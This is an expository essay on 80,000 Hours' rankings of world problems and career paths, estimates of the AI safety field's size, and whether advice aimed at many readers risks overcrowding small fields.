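# Career-advice rankings of world problems and where people entering AI safety go

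## Career-advice organisations and the AI safety field

Several non-profit organisations advise people on how to do good with their careers. The best known, 80,000 Hours, publishes a ranked list of world problems, with risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at the top. Many people who work in AI safety, or hope to, have read the list, listened to the organisation's podcast or looked for work on its job board.

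AI safety is the research, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Technical work includes alignment, which means trying to build AI systems that act as intended, and control, which means designing safeguards that keep a misaligned system from doing disastrous damage. Policy work includes drafting rules for AI developers, advising governments and campaigning. Much of the field's work is neither technical research nor policy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests options such as information security, journalism, operations management, grantmaking and "earning to give", which means taking a job partly to donate from the salary. The size of the field depends on how many of these jobs one counts.

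### How many people work on AI safety

80,000 Hours gives three figures for the number of people working on AI risk, which differ by up to a factor of ten but cover different areas of work. Co-founder Benjamin Todd puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000 in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the organisation's 2026 career guide. Its May 2026 strategy document says that "only a few thousand people" work on making advanced AI go well. Its problem list gives fewer than 10,000 people for the risks from AI as a whole.

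The three figures are compatible. Todd's 1,000 covers only the danger that people lose control of AI systems. The other two cover a wider set of dangers, including the use of AI to seize political power and to make biological weapons, and "fewer than 10,000" is only an upper limit.

Todd's figure needs correcting, though, because its source, Stephen McAleese's LessWrong post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), covers more than alignment and control. The post's total is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom roughly 600 do technical work. The other 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy, including 50 at the European AI Office, 40 at the Centre for Governance of AI and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. On this count, the number of people researching alignment and control is closer to 600 than to 1,000.

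McAleese estimated each organisation's headcount by looking at its team page, LinkedIn presence and published output, and then making what the post describes as an intuitive guess. Readers objected that the figures for the big companies (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind) looked low. One reader also noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since an earlier version of the post, and inferred that the current count probably misses a third to a half of the technical staff, which would put the true number at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method, because the new model applies each organisation's present headcount to every year since its founding. This explanation weakens the reader's inference but does not refute it.

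No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and thought that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. McAleese found that technical staff grew by about 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. If those rates held for another year, the total would have reached nearly 1,400 by autumn 2026. The best estimate of the field's size is probably between one thousand and a few thousand full-time people. By comparison, Todd writes that millions work on climate change or global health.

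### 80,000 Hours and what it offers

Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in October 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*. It is now based in London. Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career (forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years).

80,000 Hours grew up inside effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible with the time and money they have. Until April 2025 it was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects. It remains closely tied to the movement. Its review of the preceding two and a half years cites a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism in which 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else (80,000 Hours,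 2025). Its staff consider it part of the movement but aim at a much larger public, mainly English-speaking students and professionals between 18 and 45. They also count the chatbots these people consult as part of their audience, so the advice can reach someone who has never opened the website.

The main funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It also funds a large share of AI safety work, including many of the field's employers, and 80,000 Hours draws on its researchers' views when comparing problems.

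In early 2025 the organisation narrowed its main focus to AI, particularly to helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can learn the same wide range of tasks as a person. It has grown quickly, from the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff in 2020 to 37 in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) puts the figure at 50 at the start of 2026, including twelve in advising, headhunting and the job board. In May, Koehler (2026) advertised eight more openings and said the organisation planned to keep growing.

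80,000 Hours publishes its written advice mainly as problem profiles and career reviews. A problem profile makes the case for working on one world problem and explains how to help, and a career review does the same for a line of work. In September 2026, the menu on its page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed seven profiles of "core problems", beginning with loss of control over AI and ending with climate change, and six of "emerging priorities", such as the moral status of digital minds. The career reviews listed there included nine paths within AI, among them technical research, security, hardware and grantmaking.

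The career guide gathers this material into a course of reading. Penguin Random House published a new edition by Todd in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI, so the ranking on the website is now also available in bookshops.

80,000 Hours has also run a podcast since 2017, with long interviews with researchers, officials and people who work on the problems it lists. A separate video team makes documentary-style films about AI risk for a YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first long film, about *AI 2027*, a scenario for the near future of AI, had 5.1 million views by September 2025.

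The remaining channels deal with particular people and particular jobs:

- The job board is a list of vacancies that editors have picked out as valuable in themselves or as good preparation, about 5,000 a year.
- In one-to-one advising, a member of staff talks through an applicant's plans by video call, free of charge, and may introduce the applicant to people in the field.
- Headhunting works from the employer's side. De Santis (2026), in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, describes the routine: a hiring manager explains what the post needs, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines the result.

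These channels differ in how far they can tailor advice to each person. An adviser can tell one caller to try policy and the next to stay in cybersecurity, whereas everyone who opens the problem list sees the same ranking.

### How many people it reaches

The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2020. The newsletter had 562,535 subscribers at the end of 2024, about three times as many as in 2020. People spent about 375,000 hours listening to or watching the podcast.

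A good part of that growth came from paid marketing. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million between 2023 and mid-2025 on social-media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. An internal analysis in 2025 then suggested that attracting promising users through the advertisements cost more than staff had hoped, and they cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. In 2025 visits to the site fell and the newsletter grew more slowly. 80,000 Hours attributes both mainly to the marketing cut, so they are weak evidence that interest in the advice has declined. Video more than made up for the lost reading time. By September, people had already spent over twice as many hours with the organisation's material in 2025 as in all of 2024.

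These numbers don't measure how many people choose a career. A subscriber may have signed up for a free book and never opened an email. The website figures average less than a minute and a half of reading per visit, though this is a slight underestimate because the hours exclude most of the traffic from paid marketing. A small and unknown fraction of the people who see the list act on it.

### Other advisers

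80,000 Hours is one of several organisations that offer career advice or training. Probably Good gives career advice across a wider set of causes, and 80,000 Hours refers readers to it if AI does not appeal to them. Successif and High Impact Professionals work with people who have established careers. Successif concentrates on moving them into work on AI risk, while High Impact Professionals covers many causes. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in AI safety that have served for years as a first step into the field. The 80,000 Hours profile on power-seeking AI recommends the AGI safety fundamentals course, which BlueDot ran, as a good starting point.

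There are also so many fellowships, residencies and policy placements that people have begun to publish guides to them. One guide, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), is for readers with no academic or company connections. It warns that application windows are short and that many for winter programmes had closed by October. A newcomer may well read a profile at 80,000 Hours, take a course at BlueDot and then apply to a fellowship found through a guide like this, which makes it hard to credit any one adviser with the outcome.

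### Marginal impact, diminishing returns, counterfactual impact and herding

The dispute over whether all this advice helps turns on a few ideas from economics.

Marginal impact is the good that one more person would do, as distinct from the average good done by each person already there. Ten lifeguards on a beach may save twenty swimmers in a summer, an average of two each, but if they can already see all of the water, an eleventh would save nobody. Someone deciding whether to become the eleventh should therefore ignore the average. 80,000 Hours frames its list as a search for the problems where "an additional person can have the greatest social impact".

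The lifeguards also illustrate diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra person to add less than the one before. The same thing happens when friends help someone move house. Two can carry the sofa, a third can take the boxes and a fourth can hold the door, but by the eighth, people are getting in each other's way. How soon this happens depends on the size of the house and on whether anybody is directing the work. In a field such as AI safety, the equivalents are money, managers and well-defined projects.

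Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or piece of advice. Someone who calls an ambulance when three others are already on the phone makes no difference, because the ambulance would have come anyway. Similarly, someone who takes a job that the runner-up would have done almost as well adds only the small difference in how well they do it. An adviser who persuades a student to do what the student was about to do adds nothing, or perhaps brings the decision forward by a few months. 80,000 Hours tried to measure the counterfactual impact of its headhunting in 2025 and reported 15 placements in which the employer had not been considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. Its staff say firm answers are difficult to get even for headhunting, where they know the names of everyone involved. Such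 answers are far harder to get for a web page with millions of visits.

Herding means that many people make the same choice because they follow one another or the same source. Suppose a newspaper names a café the best in town. On Saturday its readers queue there, and passers-by see the queue and join it, while an equally good café next door has free tables. The queue mostly reflects one critic's opinion. If all those people had tried both cafés and preferred the first, the queue would be just as long, but that would not be herding, and a stranger could learn something about the coffee from the queue's length. Herding does not always do harm, since a café with enough room and staff can still serve everyone.

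80,000 Hours accepts much of this. On its problem list, it explains that extra work on a problem achieves less as more people join, and that a group too large for one problem would do better to spread out. It wants most of the people who engage with its advice to aim for one of its listed problems, but doesn't want them all to choose the top one or two. It also assumes that most of the world will ignore its advice, and says it will change the advice if that stops being true.

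The assumption is plainly right for the world as a whole, but less obviously right for a field this small. One per cent of the newsletter's subscribers at the end of 2024 was about 5,600 people, five times McAleese's count of everyone working in AI safety. Most of them will never apply for a job in the field, and it may have room for many of those who do. But a source with that many readers can plausibly change the conditions its advice describes. It is unclear whether thousands of people reading the same list will fill the gaps it points to or end up competing for the same jobs.

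## How 80,000 Hours ranks problems and roles

80,000 Hours ranks world problems by how much good it expects one more person to do by working on each. Nobody can measure that directly, so its staff split the question into three: how large the problem is (scale), how little work already goes into it (neglectedness), and how much progress more work would bring (solvability). Coefficient Giving devised the scheme, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

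### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns each factor into a ratio:

- Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra person brings.

The ratios multiply:

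good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done per extra person, or marginal impact.

Suppose a disease destroys 100,000 years of healthy life every year, 200 people work on it, and doubling their number would get rid of 10% of the disease. Another 200 people then join, and before they have had time to reduce the disease, a newcomer considers the problem.

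| | 200 people at work | 400 people at work |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: healthy years saved per 1% of the problem solved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Solvability: % of the problem solved per 1% more effort | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more effort per extra person | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Healthy years saved per extra person | 50 | 25 |

The disease is as bad and as treatable as before, but one more person now enlarges the group by a smaller percentage, so the newcomer's expected contribution halves.

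The halving assumes that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* treats this as the most plausible pattern and draws from it the rule of thumb that if two problems are equally large and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder. The guide allows for exceptions in fields with fewer than about 100 people, where each newcomer may add more than the last.

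On a logarithmic curve, the figure of 50 is an average over the next 200 people. The first would save about 72 healthy years and the last about 36, so early arrivals achieve more than the formula suggests and late ones less. The same correction applies to every problem, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

The framework uses a points system so that users can add scores instead of multiplying very large and very small numbers. Two extra points mean ten times as much. On headcount alone, a problem with 1,000 full-time workers gets 6 points for neglectedness and one with 10,000 gets 4. The competing estimates of the AI safety field's size therefore change its score by about two points at most.

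The scores 80,000 Hours gives to problems are very rough. It treats a gap of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call, and is reasonably confident in a difference only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. Doubling the number of people working on a problem lowers its score by only 0.6 of a point, so a field could grow several times over before the scores gave a clear reason to rank it lower. The scores also mainly count people already working on a problem. 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading, but admits that it has no general way to account for future effort, such as that of people still in training.

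The units cancel only because 80,000 Hours changed its definition of solvability in February 2017. Before then, staff scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve, which might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for a slow one.

The same revision limited neglectedness to resources that people devote to a problem on purpose, because counting accidental help had proved impractical. For example, a lot of biomedical research is relevant to ageing but isn't intended to address it. Accidental help is supposed to be counted under solvability instead. If other people have already tried most of the promising ideas while working on something else, doubling the deliberate effort will achieve less.

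Solvability is still the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast. Staff can extrapolate from the results of past spending on malaria or HIV, but for problems that need new ideas, including most of those raised by advanced AI, they rely on judgement and, ideally, a survey of experts.

The result also depends on how broadly a problem is defined. "Combating malaria" scores better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A list that mixes narrow and broad problems can therefore make the narrow ones look better by comparison. The current list probably does this to some extent, since it divides AI into several problems but treats global health and climate change as one problem each.

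### Who supplies the judgements

80,000 Hours ranks the problems on its current list but doesn't give them scores. Its judgements of scale, neglectedness and solvability draw mainly on people who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. It names two examples: Coefficient Giving, its main funder, and Forethought, an Oxford research group that 80,000 Hours co-founder MacAskill set up to study how AI will affect society. Because of these ties, all three organisations could easily share the same mistakes. For earlier versions of the list, at least, one staff member gathered opinions from colleagues and outside advisers and then made the final decision, without a vote or a formula.

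80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ranking of problems is wrong in at least some ways, and describes its research as modest for so large a question. It also warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI will go out of date, because it stopped actively investigating them in 2025. The lower half of the list is therefore less reliable than the top, and new evidence about, for example, factory farming may take a long time to change it.

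The ranking depends heavily on values and on expectations about AI. 80,000 Hours says its main assumptions are that AGI may arrive soon and transform the world, that extreme risks deserve special weight, that future generations matter, and that work with very uncertain results can still be worth doing. A reader who rejected all of these would rank factory farming and global health higher, and one who also gave no weight to animals might put global health first. Someone who cared only about people alive today but expected transformative AGI by 2030 could still plausibly put AI and pandemics at the top.

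80,000 Hours claims that, other things equal, work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable in expectation as work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. This doesn't mean that working on AI is 100 times as valuable as working on the next problem on the list.

The best evidence for the claim comes from global health. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd argues that the same resources should go about 20 times as far among the world's poorest people, because they are over 20 times poorer than poor people in rich countries. Choosing the most effective health programmes might add another factor of five, for a total of 100. Todd checks this estimate against actual prices. Health services and government agencies in Britain and the United States will pay over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell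 has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, a difference of roughly 300 times.

Nobody has measured how much a year's work on AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so the figure for AI has no comparable evidence behind it. 80,000 Hours ranks AI at the top because of the size of the stakes and the small number of people working on the problem. Both may be sound reasons, but the size of the stakes is a judgement about events that have never happened.

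The organisation's scores once implied even larger gaps. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' 2016 analysis rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, then its lowest-rated area. If health in developing countries is 100 times more promising than familiar causes at home, AI risk would have been 100,000 times more promising than those causes. 80,000 Hours has since cautioned that real differences are smaller than its scores imply. An extreme score may be an error, and work that seems unimportant today can turn out to be unexpectedly useful.

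### The list from 2009 to 2024

Todd recounts that he and MacAskill made global health their first priority after coming across data in 2009 showing that some health treatments do far more good per dollar than others. They then came to see factory farming as larger and more neglected, with around a trillion animals dying each year and only about $400 million a year in philanthropy to help them. Next they considered future generations, who could be so numerous that any permanent catastrophe would be enormous in scale. This reasoning led 80,000 Hours to write about catastrophic pandemics in 2014.

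80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016 and has kept it there since. Todd and colleagues had been looking for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and AI seemed the most likely candidate. That same year, a neural network mastered the game of Go much sooner than expected. Scale was a major reason for these early changes in ranking, because each brought in a larger group of beings whose interests counted.

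80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (October 2024) moved climate change from the group of most pressing problems to a place alongside global health. Todd argues for ranking it below pandemics on both scale and neglectedness. Even the worst scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change leave most of the Earth habitable, and climate finance is about $1.6 trillion a year, compared with probably less than $10 billion for preventing the worst pandemics.

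### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AGI. AI was already at the top of its ranking, so the decision mainly changed what staff spent their time on. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons: AGI might arrive soon, the laws and norms that will govern it were still open to influence, and the organisation had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

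Existing articles on other problems stayed online, but staff would promote them less and write hardly any new ones. The job board would still list vacancies in other fields, but with a higher bar for inclusion. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this would leave those fields more neglected, and hoped other people would start advisory organisations for them.

Some readers objected when 80,000 Hours announced the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One of them, Rocky, thought the new direction valuable but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it under another name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation, a place in search results and advice for people with many different views. Rocky argued that newer and smaller projects could not soon replace that, and that promising people would find it harder to get into other fields. Rocky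 added that some of those fields might matter even more if AGI was close. Experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics, for example, would need to do their best work in the next few years, whether or not they believed the AI forecasts.

A member of staff replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the more important decision was what to do with its existing staff, website and connections. The staff member said the current site did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. The general career guide would remain, and work on pandemics or nuclear weapons would still count where it helped the world cope with AI. The staff member also acknowledged that a narrower organisation might lose its traditional audience and end up with less influence, even on AI.

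The two sides disagreed more about how 80,000 Hours should use its established name than about the facts. Staff wanted to use its reach for AI, while Rocky wanted to keep it for people who had not yet chosen a cause. Another commenter thought 80,000 Hours had already lost much of its breadth, because it had concentrated on global catastrophes and the long-term future for years. The ranking's history partly supports this, but the organisation was still publishing new research on other problems until the decision ended most of it.

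Another weakness is that 80,000 Hours never said what would make it reverse course. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the strategy, planned to identify warning signs later, and promised to review its priorities after 2025.

One premise of 80,000 Hours' strategy has since changed. Until January 2026, the announcement on its website referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and according to a footnote, staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Keeping the same strategy is defensible, since a few more years hardly remove the case for preparing, but 80,000 Hours has not stated what would lead it to change course, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what evidence would be enough.

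### The list since June 2025

The new strategy soon changed 80,000 Hours' list of problems. In June 2025, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* replaced several separate categories with one ranking. It added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top. The section on emerging problems now focused on issues that AI might create or worsen, such as the moral status of digital minds. Nuclear weapons no longer had their own entry and were included under great power conflict.

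80,000 Hours also removed three "meta" problems from its list: building effective altruism, improving how institutions make decisions, and research into global priorities. Staff still considered them very important, but they are ways of working on other problems, which made it hard to rank them against the problems they were meant to help solve.

The May 2026 strategy document confirmed 80,000 Hours' focus on AI, describing the largest dangers from advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". 80,000 Hours also calls itself cause-neutral, meaning that it would change its priorities and activities if it came to believe that something else mattered more, but it still sets no threshold for such a change.

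The main list appears to have changed little later in 2026. In June the website's menu listed power-seeking AI first among the core problems, followed by concentration of power, man-made pandemics and conflict between great powers. Factory farming came fifth, ahead of global health and climate change. By mid-September 80,000 Hours had renamed the first item "loss of control" but kept the order. It announced no reordering in its autumn posts, up to *Earning to give* in late November.

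### The ranking of roles

80,000 Hours assesses career paths separately from problems, because knowing a problem's rank is not enough to decide whether to become a researcher, a civil servant or a fundraiser. In September 2025, its career reviews page had a main list of eleven paths, roughly in order of expected impact. The order assumed that the organisation's view of world problems was right and that the reader would fit every path equally well. A second group of paths was unranked.

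AI governance and policy held first place on that list. It had moved up from second in August 2024, when 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) swapped it with technical safety research. 80,000 Hours made the change partly because the number of governance jobs was growing particularly fast, governments seemed readier to act, and AI companies had begun to resist regulation, so supporters of sensible rules might need more help. It also thought policy could address deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, could buy time for technical work, and might be the only way to ensure that companies used the safety methods researchers invented.

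80,000 Hours also gave the reason that governance was still less developed than technical research, which suggests that an extra person could do more there. It also cited the many people with strong technical records who were already moving into governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference. Their choices are some evidence that the work is valuable, but each person who moves makes the field a little less neglected, which weakens the first reason.

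80,000 Hours considers personal fit after the ranking, recommending that readers list promising paths and then choose among them mainly by how well each one suits them. The framework allows up to four extra points for fit, which is a factor of 100, and 80,000 Hours reports that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Fit matters most in research and in founding organisations, and less in earning to give, where the person contributes money. On these figures, a job that suits someone very well can easily be a better choice than one several places higher on either ranking.

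Readers with different talents who follow this advice should go in different directions. But 80,000 Hours also cautions them against dismissing an unfamiliar problem too quickly, because people tend to stick with what they already do and underestimate how much their interests can change. For groups that coordinate, it recommends a "portfolio approach", in which members ask how people should ideally be distributed across problems and where each member has an advantage over the others. This requires knowing what the rest of the group is doing, which someone reading the list alone usually doesn't.

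In 2026 the ranking of roles gave way to something looser. By June, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* had more than 20 paths in two groups. Six came first and carried the label "Key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding (bringing more people into the field)
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance, which applies technical expertise to policy.

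The remaining paths followed, mostly in alphabetical order. Governance no longer headed a ranked list, because 80,000 Hours had divided it into narrower paths, of which only technical governance had the label. Technical safety research, which ranked first until August 2024, now had no label and was listed between AI safety advocacy and work on AI in China. 80,000 Hours still counts it among the highest-impact careers it knows of, but newcomers who look first at the labelled paths will now find roles in recruiting, funding and organising other people before they find research.

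## The case that rankings send people where they are needed

80,000 Hours argues that its rankings spread people out, because most people who want to do good choose familiar causes and a ranking by marginal impact directs some of them to neglected problems. If one of those problems starts to attract enough people, staff can revise the list. Staff also think they have too few readers to change how people are distributed overall. That last claim is the weakest, because although it is true of the world's workforce, it is not true of a field with a few thousand people.

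### Why large problems can stay nearly empty

People choose jobs partly for salary and prestige, and partly because they know someone who does similar work. Salaries correct some shortages, since a hospital that needs nurses can offer higher pay. But many of those who would benefit from the work 80,000 Hours recommends, such as farmed animals and people not yet born, can't pay for it.

People who set out to do good only partly make up for this. According to 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems*, most such people in rich countries work on health, poverty and education at home, while health in poor countries gets only 4% of charitable donations. Ordinary careers advice rarely compares how much good different jobs do, so it gives them little reason to consider other problems.

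Qureshi (2026) similarly argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that existing incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious AI risks. A company can sell a more capable model, but if it prevents a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

This is good evidence that attention is uneven, but it doesn't show what readers of 80,000 Hours would have done without its advice. AI is far better known than it was in 2016, and a safety job at a leading AI company now offers money and prestige. Some people would want those jobs even if nobody published a ranking. The argument is stronger for obscure work, such as preventing AI-enabled power grabs, which 80,000 Hours describes as a completely new field with only a handful of people.

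### The world portfolio

80,000 Hours asks readers to picture all the world's work on social problems as one portfolio, like an investor's holdings. Readers then consider how people and money would ideally be divided among the problems, and which problems are furthest from that ideal. Its *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?* advises readers to look for "the biggest gaps in the world portfolio".

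The ideal division of people among problems is one where moving anyone from one problem to another would do no additional good. Suppose a town has 100 volunteers and would ideally have 60 at the food bank, 30 on flood defences and 10 on the rescue boat, but the actual numbers are 75, 24 and 1. The food bank should still have the most people. A new volunteer should probably join the boat, but if all 100 volunteers followed that advice, nobody would run the food bank.

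A problem can therefore rank first even if most people should work on something else. 80,000 Hours points out that the world wouldn't function if everyone tried to prevent an AI takeover, and it doesn't want even its own audience to work only on its top problems. It also says the list "would need to be totally different" if everyone followed its advice, which it thinks will probably never happen.

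The formula behind the ranking already takes account of how many people work on each problem, which answers the simplest objection, that a popular list must send people to crowded areas. A critic has to show that the count is out of date, or that readers arrive faster than staff revise it.

### Revising the list as problems fill

80,000 Hours expects to revise the list often. When it added AI-enabled power grabs in June 2025, it thought the problem might deserve even more attention than the risk of AI systems seizing control. It also warned that the problem might turn out to be less pressing as more people worked on it.

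The organisation has changed course before, most clearly in its advice about roles. According to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*, it strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years, and from around 2015 it favoured research, advocacy and policy. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017) apologised for how loosely 80,000 Hours had talked about "replaceability", the idea that taking a job achieves little if someone else would have done it almost as well. Many people had concluded that they should earn money and donate it instead of working for a charity.

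80,000 Hours has also acknowledged that its advice to build "flexible career capital", meaning skills and credentials useful in many jobs, encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering when they could have become experts on pressing problems. These cases show that the organisation corrects its advice, but that readers can act on a mistake before it does.

There is less evidence that it would lower a problem's rank because enough people had joined the field. The June 2025 revision lowered none for that reason. AI has stayed at the top since 2016 while the field has grown. McAleese estimated about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, although some of the increase may come from better counting.

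On 80,000 Hours' points system, that growth would lower AI's neglectedness score by slightly less than one point, too little to justify moving AI down the ranking. A field would have to grow about thirtyfold to lose three points. The scores can reflect a very large change in the world's priorities, but they are too coarse to show that a small field has become overcrowded.

### How readers can coordinate

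Todd wrote about what people should do when others respond to the same advice, first in 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) and then more fully in its *Doing good together* (2018). He argues against "single-player" thinking, in which a person treats everyone else's choices as fixed and picks whatever adds the most. This works for a donor whose fellow donors give out of emotional attachment and won't change their plans, but it fails in a community whose members watch one another and fill the gaps they see.

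Todd's main example is a job that either Amy or Bob could do. On a single-player view, Amy achieves little by taking it, because Bob would have done it anyway. But if Amy takes the job, Bob is free to do something else. Todd therefore calculates:

Amy's impact = value of the job − value that would have happened anyway + value of what Bob does instead

Suppose the job is worth 10 units, and there is a 90% chance that Bob would have taken it and done it equally well. Under single-player thinking, Amy gets credit for 1 unit. If Bob's next-best job is worth 6 units, she also adds 90% of 6, or 5.4, for a total of 6.4.

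80,000 Hours saw the effect of single-player thinking when it was hiring a researcher. Several candidates worried about being replaceable and didn't join. It hired Rob Wiblin, who had to leave his job running the Centre for Effective Altruism, another of the movement's organisations. A colleague from a third project then moved half of his time to Wiblin's old job, and that project had to look for a new director. 80,000 Hours thought Wiblin was probably better than the alternatives, but hiring someone else would have avoided two disruptive transitions.

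Todd's calculation depends on what happens to Bob. Amy has added a good deal if Bob shares her aims and finds other useful work, but much less if he spends a year applying for similar jobs and then gives up.

#### Two friends and the choice between earning and working

Todd's own career shows why two people with the same aims may need different jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, he and a friend called Matt were both considering working there. The organisation would never have existed if both had taken well-paid jobs instead, but if both had worked for it, raising money would have been much harder and growth slower. Matt could earn much more than Todd, and Todd seemed better suited to running the organisation. So Todd ran it, while Matt earned to give and became one of its largest early donors. Matt also provided the first funding for several other charities.

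They divided the work by comparative advantage, with each person doing what they are best at relative to the others. In Todd's example, a community needs one researcher and one person to do outreach. Charlie would produce two units of good in research and one in outreach. Dora would produce ten in research and no more than two in outreach. The pair produce 11 units with Dora in research and Charlie in outreach, but at most four the other way round, so Charlie should do outreach even though he is better at research.

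#### Dividing a whole community

The "portfolio approach" applies the same reasoning to thousands of people. Members start from a list of opportunities good enough for the community to take, and each asks which move would bring the community closer to the ideal distribution. For example, the doctor Greg Lewis thought AI might be the more important problem but chose to work on pandemics, where his medical training gave him an advantage over other members.

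80,000 Hours offers a rough division for a community that agrees completely about its priorities:

| Area | Share of the community |
|---|---|
| The most effective problem | 40% |
| The next one or two problems | 23% |
| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% |
| Research into which problems matter most | 12% |
| Areas with a high chance of success | 10% |

Any of these figures could easily change by ten percentage points or more. They also rest on the assumption that each area has similar room for more resources. Still, 80,000 Hours would put well under half of a like-minded community on its top problem.

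One reason to spread out is to explore. Someone who tries an unfamiliar problem and finds it promising can tell thousands of others, so the discovery is worth far more to a community than to one person acting alone. 80,000 Hours suggests that a community devote 5% to 30% of its resources to exploring, which would mean 150 to 900 people in a community of 3,000 dedicated members. 80,000 Hours guesses that the real number is lower, because almost everyone either clusters in the top few areas or works on problems that are already popular.

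The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate. She distinguishes this from the more radical criticism that effective altruism must treat groups as agents in their own right, and thinks individuals can recognise the need to coordinate and act on it without such a theory.

Todd and Matt could settle their plans by talking to each other, but thousands of strangers can't. 80,000 Hours instead recommends that people ask hiring managers how they compare with other applicants, and consult surveys of which skills are common. The survey it links to is from 2019, and 80,000 Hours itself warns that the future distribution of skills matters more than the present one. Todd explains well how a community should divide its work, but most readers lack the information to divide it that way.

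### Few readers beside the world, many beside the field

80,000 Hours thinks it is "safe to assume" that most of the world will carry on as before whatever it recommends, and this is clearly right. Well over three billion people have jobs, and at the end of 2024 its newsletter had fewer than one subscriber for every 5,000 of them. Even if every subscriber changed career, the world would still have nearly all of its teachers and nurses.

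But the number of people trying to enter AI safety determines how crowded it is, and many of them read 80,000 Hours. The table compares the organisation's 2024 audience figures with two estimates of the field's size: McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents and 80,000 Hours' upper limit of 10,000 people working on all risks from AI.

| 80,000 Hours in 2024 | Number | Per 100 people in a field of 1,100 | Per 100 people in a field of 10,000 |
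|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | 562,535 | about 51,000 | about 5,600 |
| Applications for one-to-one advice | 9,444 | 859 | 94 |
| Advising calls | 1,317 | 120 | 13 |
| Known placements through the job board | 142 | 13 | 1.4 |

These figures cover every problem 80,000 Hours advised on in the year before it narrowed its focus to AI, and include some people who already worked in the field. The count of placements is incomplete, and the true number may be up to three times as high. Even so, applications for advice in a single year nearly matched the largest estimate of the field's size.

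The assumption therefore fails for the fields at the top of the list, though it holds for the world as a whole. It is least safe for the newest fields, since ten readers who join a field of ten people double it. In Todd's own account of coordination, treating other people's choices as fixed is reasonable only when they don't respond. But people who read the same list may well respond to it in the same way.

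A small field could become overcrowded long before most of the world had heard of the list, so the promise to change the advice once most of the world responds sets the threshold too high.

### Whether the field is still far too small

The best reply is that a rush of new people may do no harm if the field should be many times larger. Qureshi thinks the possible changes are large enough to justify far more people than the few thousand now working in the field.

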